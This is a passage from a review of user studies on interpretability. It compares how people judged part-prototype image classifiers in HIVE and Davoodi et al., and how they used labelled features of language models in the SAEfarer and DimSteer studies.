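Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to HIVE's design. Different people may use a graded similarity scale differently. The rectangles that mark a match can cover much more than the area the network responds to. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, which does not reflect the way many prototype networks compute their answers. It tested only two prototype networks, on one collection of photos.

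Their own experiments covered six prototype networks and three image collections, one of birds, one of cars, and one of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They also included ACE, which clusters image segments. Participants who passed a qualification test compared two images or two matches at a time, with an outline marking the area of strong activation. They could answer "both" or "none".

Participants accepted 95 per cent of TesNet's prototypes as showing a relevant part of the subject, 90 per cent of ProtoTree's and 66 per cent of ProtoPNet's. But they saw a prototype and the matching part of a photo as similar only 43 per cent of the time for TesNet, 40 per cent for ProtoPNet and less often for the other networks. This agrees with HIVE's conclusion about similarity, although the two studies had different designs.

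In a third experiment, participants guessed the model's answer from its ten most active prototypes, each shown with its relative strength and a number that stood for its class. They were right 96 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 85 to 93 per cent for three other networks, but only 49 per cent for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several classes.

These scores are much higher than HIVE's, but the task was easier because participants could compare the strengths for each class number without looking at the pictures. The team also used only photos for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer, which was true of only 12 per cent of ProtoPool's answers on the bird photos. People can therefore follow ProtoPNet's last step and predict its answer while rejecting most of the matches behind it.

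Neither HIVE nor the experiments by Davoodi and colleagues compared people's decisions with those of an unaided or label-only group, so they don't show whether prototypes help people identify birds.

### Features of language models

There is even less evidence about people who use the labelled features of language models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining text classifiers. For a model that sorts news articles into four topics, the tool ranks 6,144 latents by their link to a particular kind of answer or mistake. For example, a user can list the latents most often active when the model mislabels a science article as business.

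Five doctoral students who work on interpretability explored this model for half an hour each. They found the rankings helpful but wanted whole articles instead of short extracts, because they sometimes could not tell from an extract whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. A latent could also activate differently on an extract when a student copied it into the test box without the surrounding text. Some students doubted the quality of the latents. The evaluation had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy, so it shows how the tool could improve but not whether it helps people find more errors.

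*DimSteer* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which 16 people used the same language model to revise texts both with sliders for automatically discovered aspects of style and with ordinary written instructions. The questions were about effort, control and preference, which matter for a writing tool but do not show whether the users understood the model.

Of the four kinds of explanatory unit, only bottleneck concepts have had a large test of people's decisions with both comparison groups. That test used two classes and six concepts at a time. Most experiments on features discovered in image networks, including the user study of UnCLE, tested whether people could predict the model's output. The original experiment on concept activation vectors tested people on saliency maps, not on TCAV scores.
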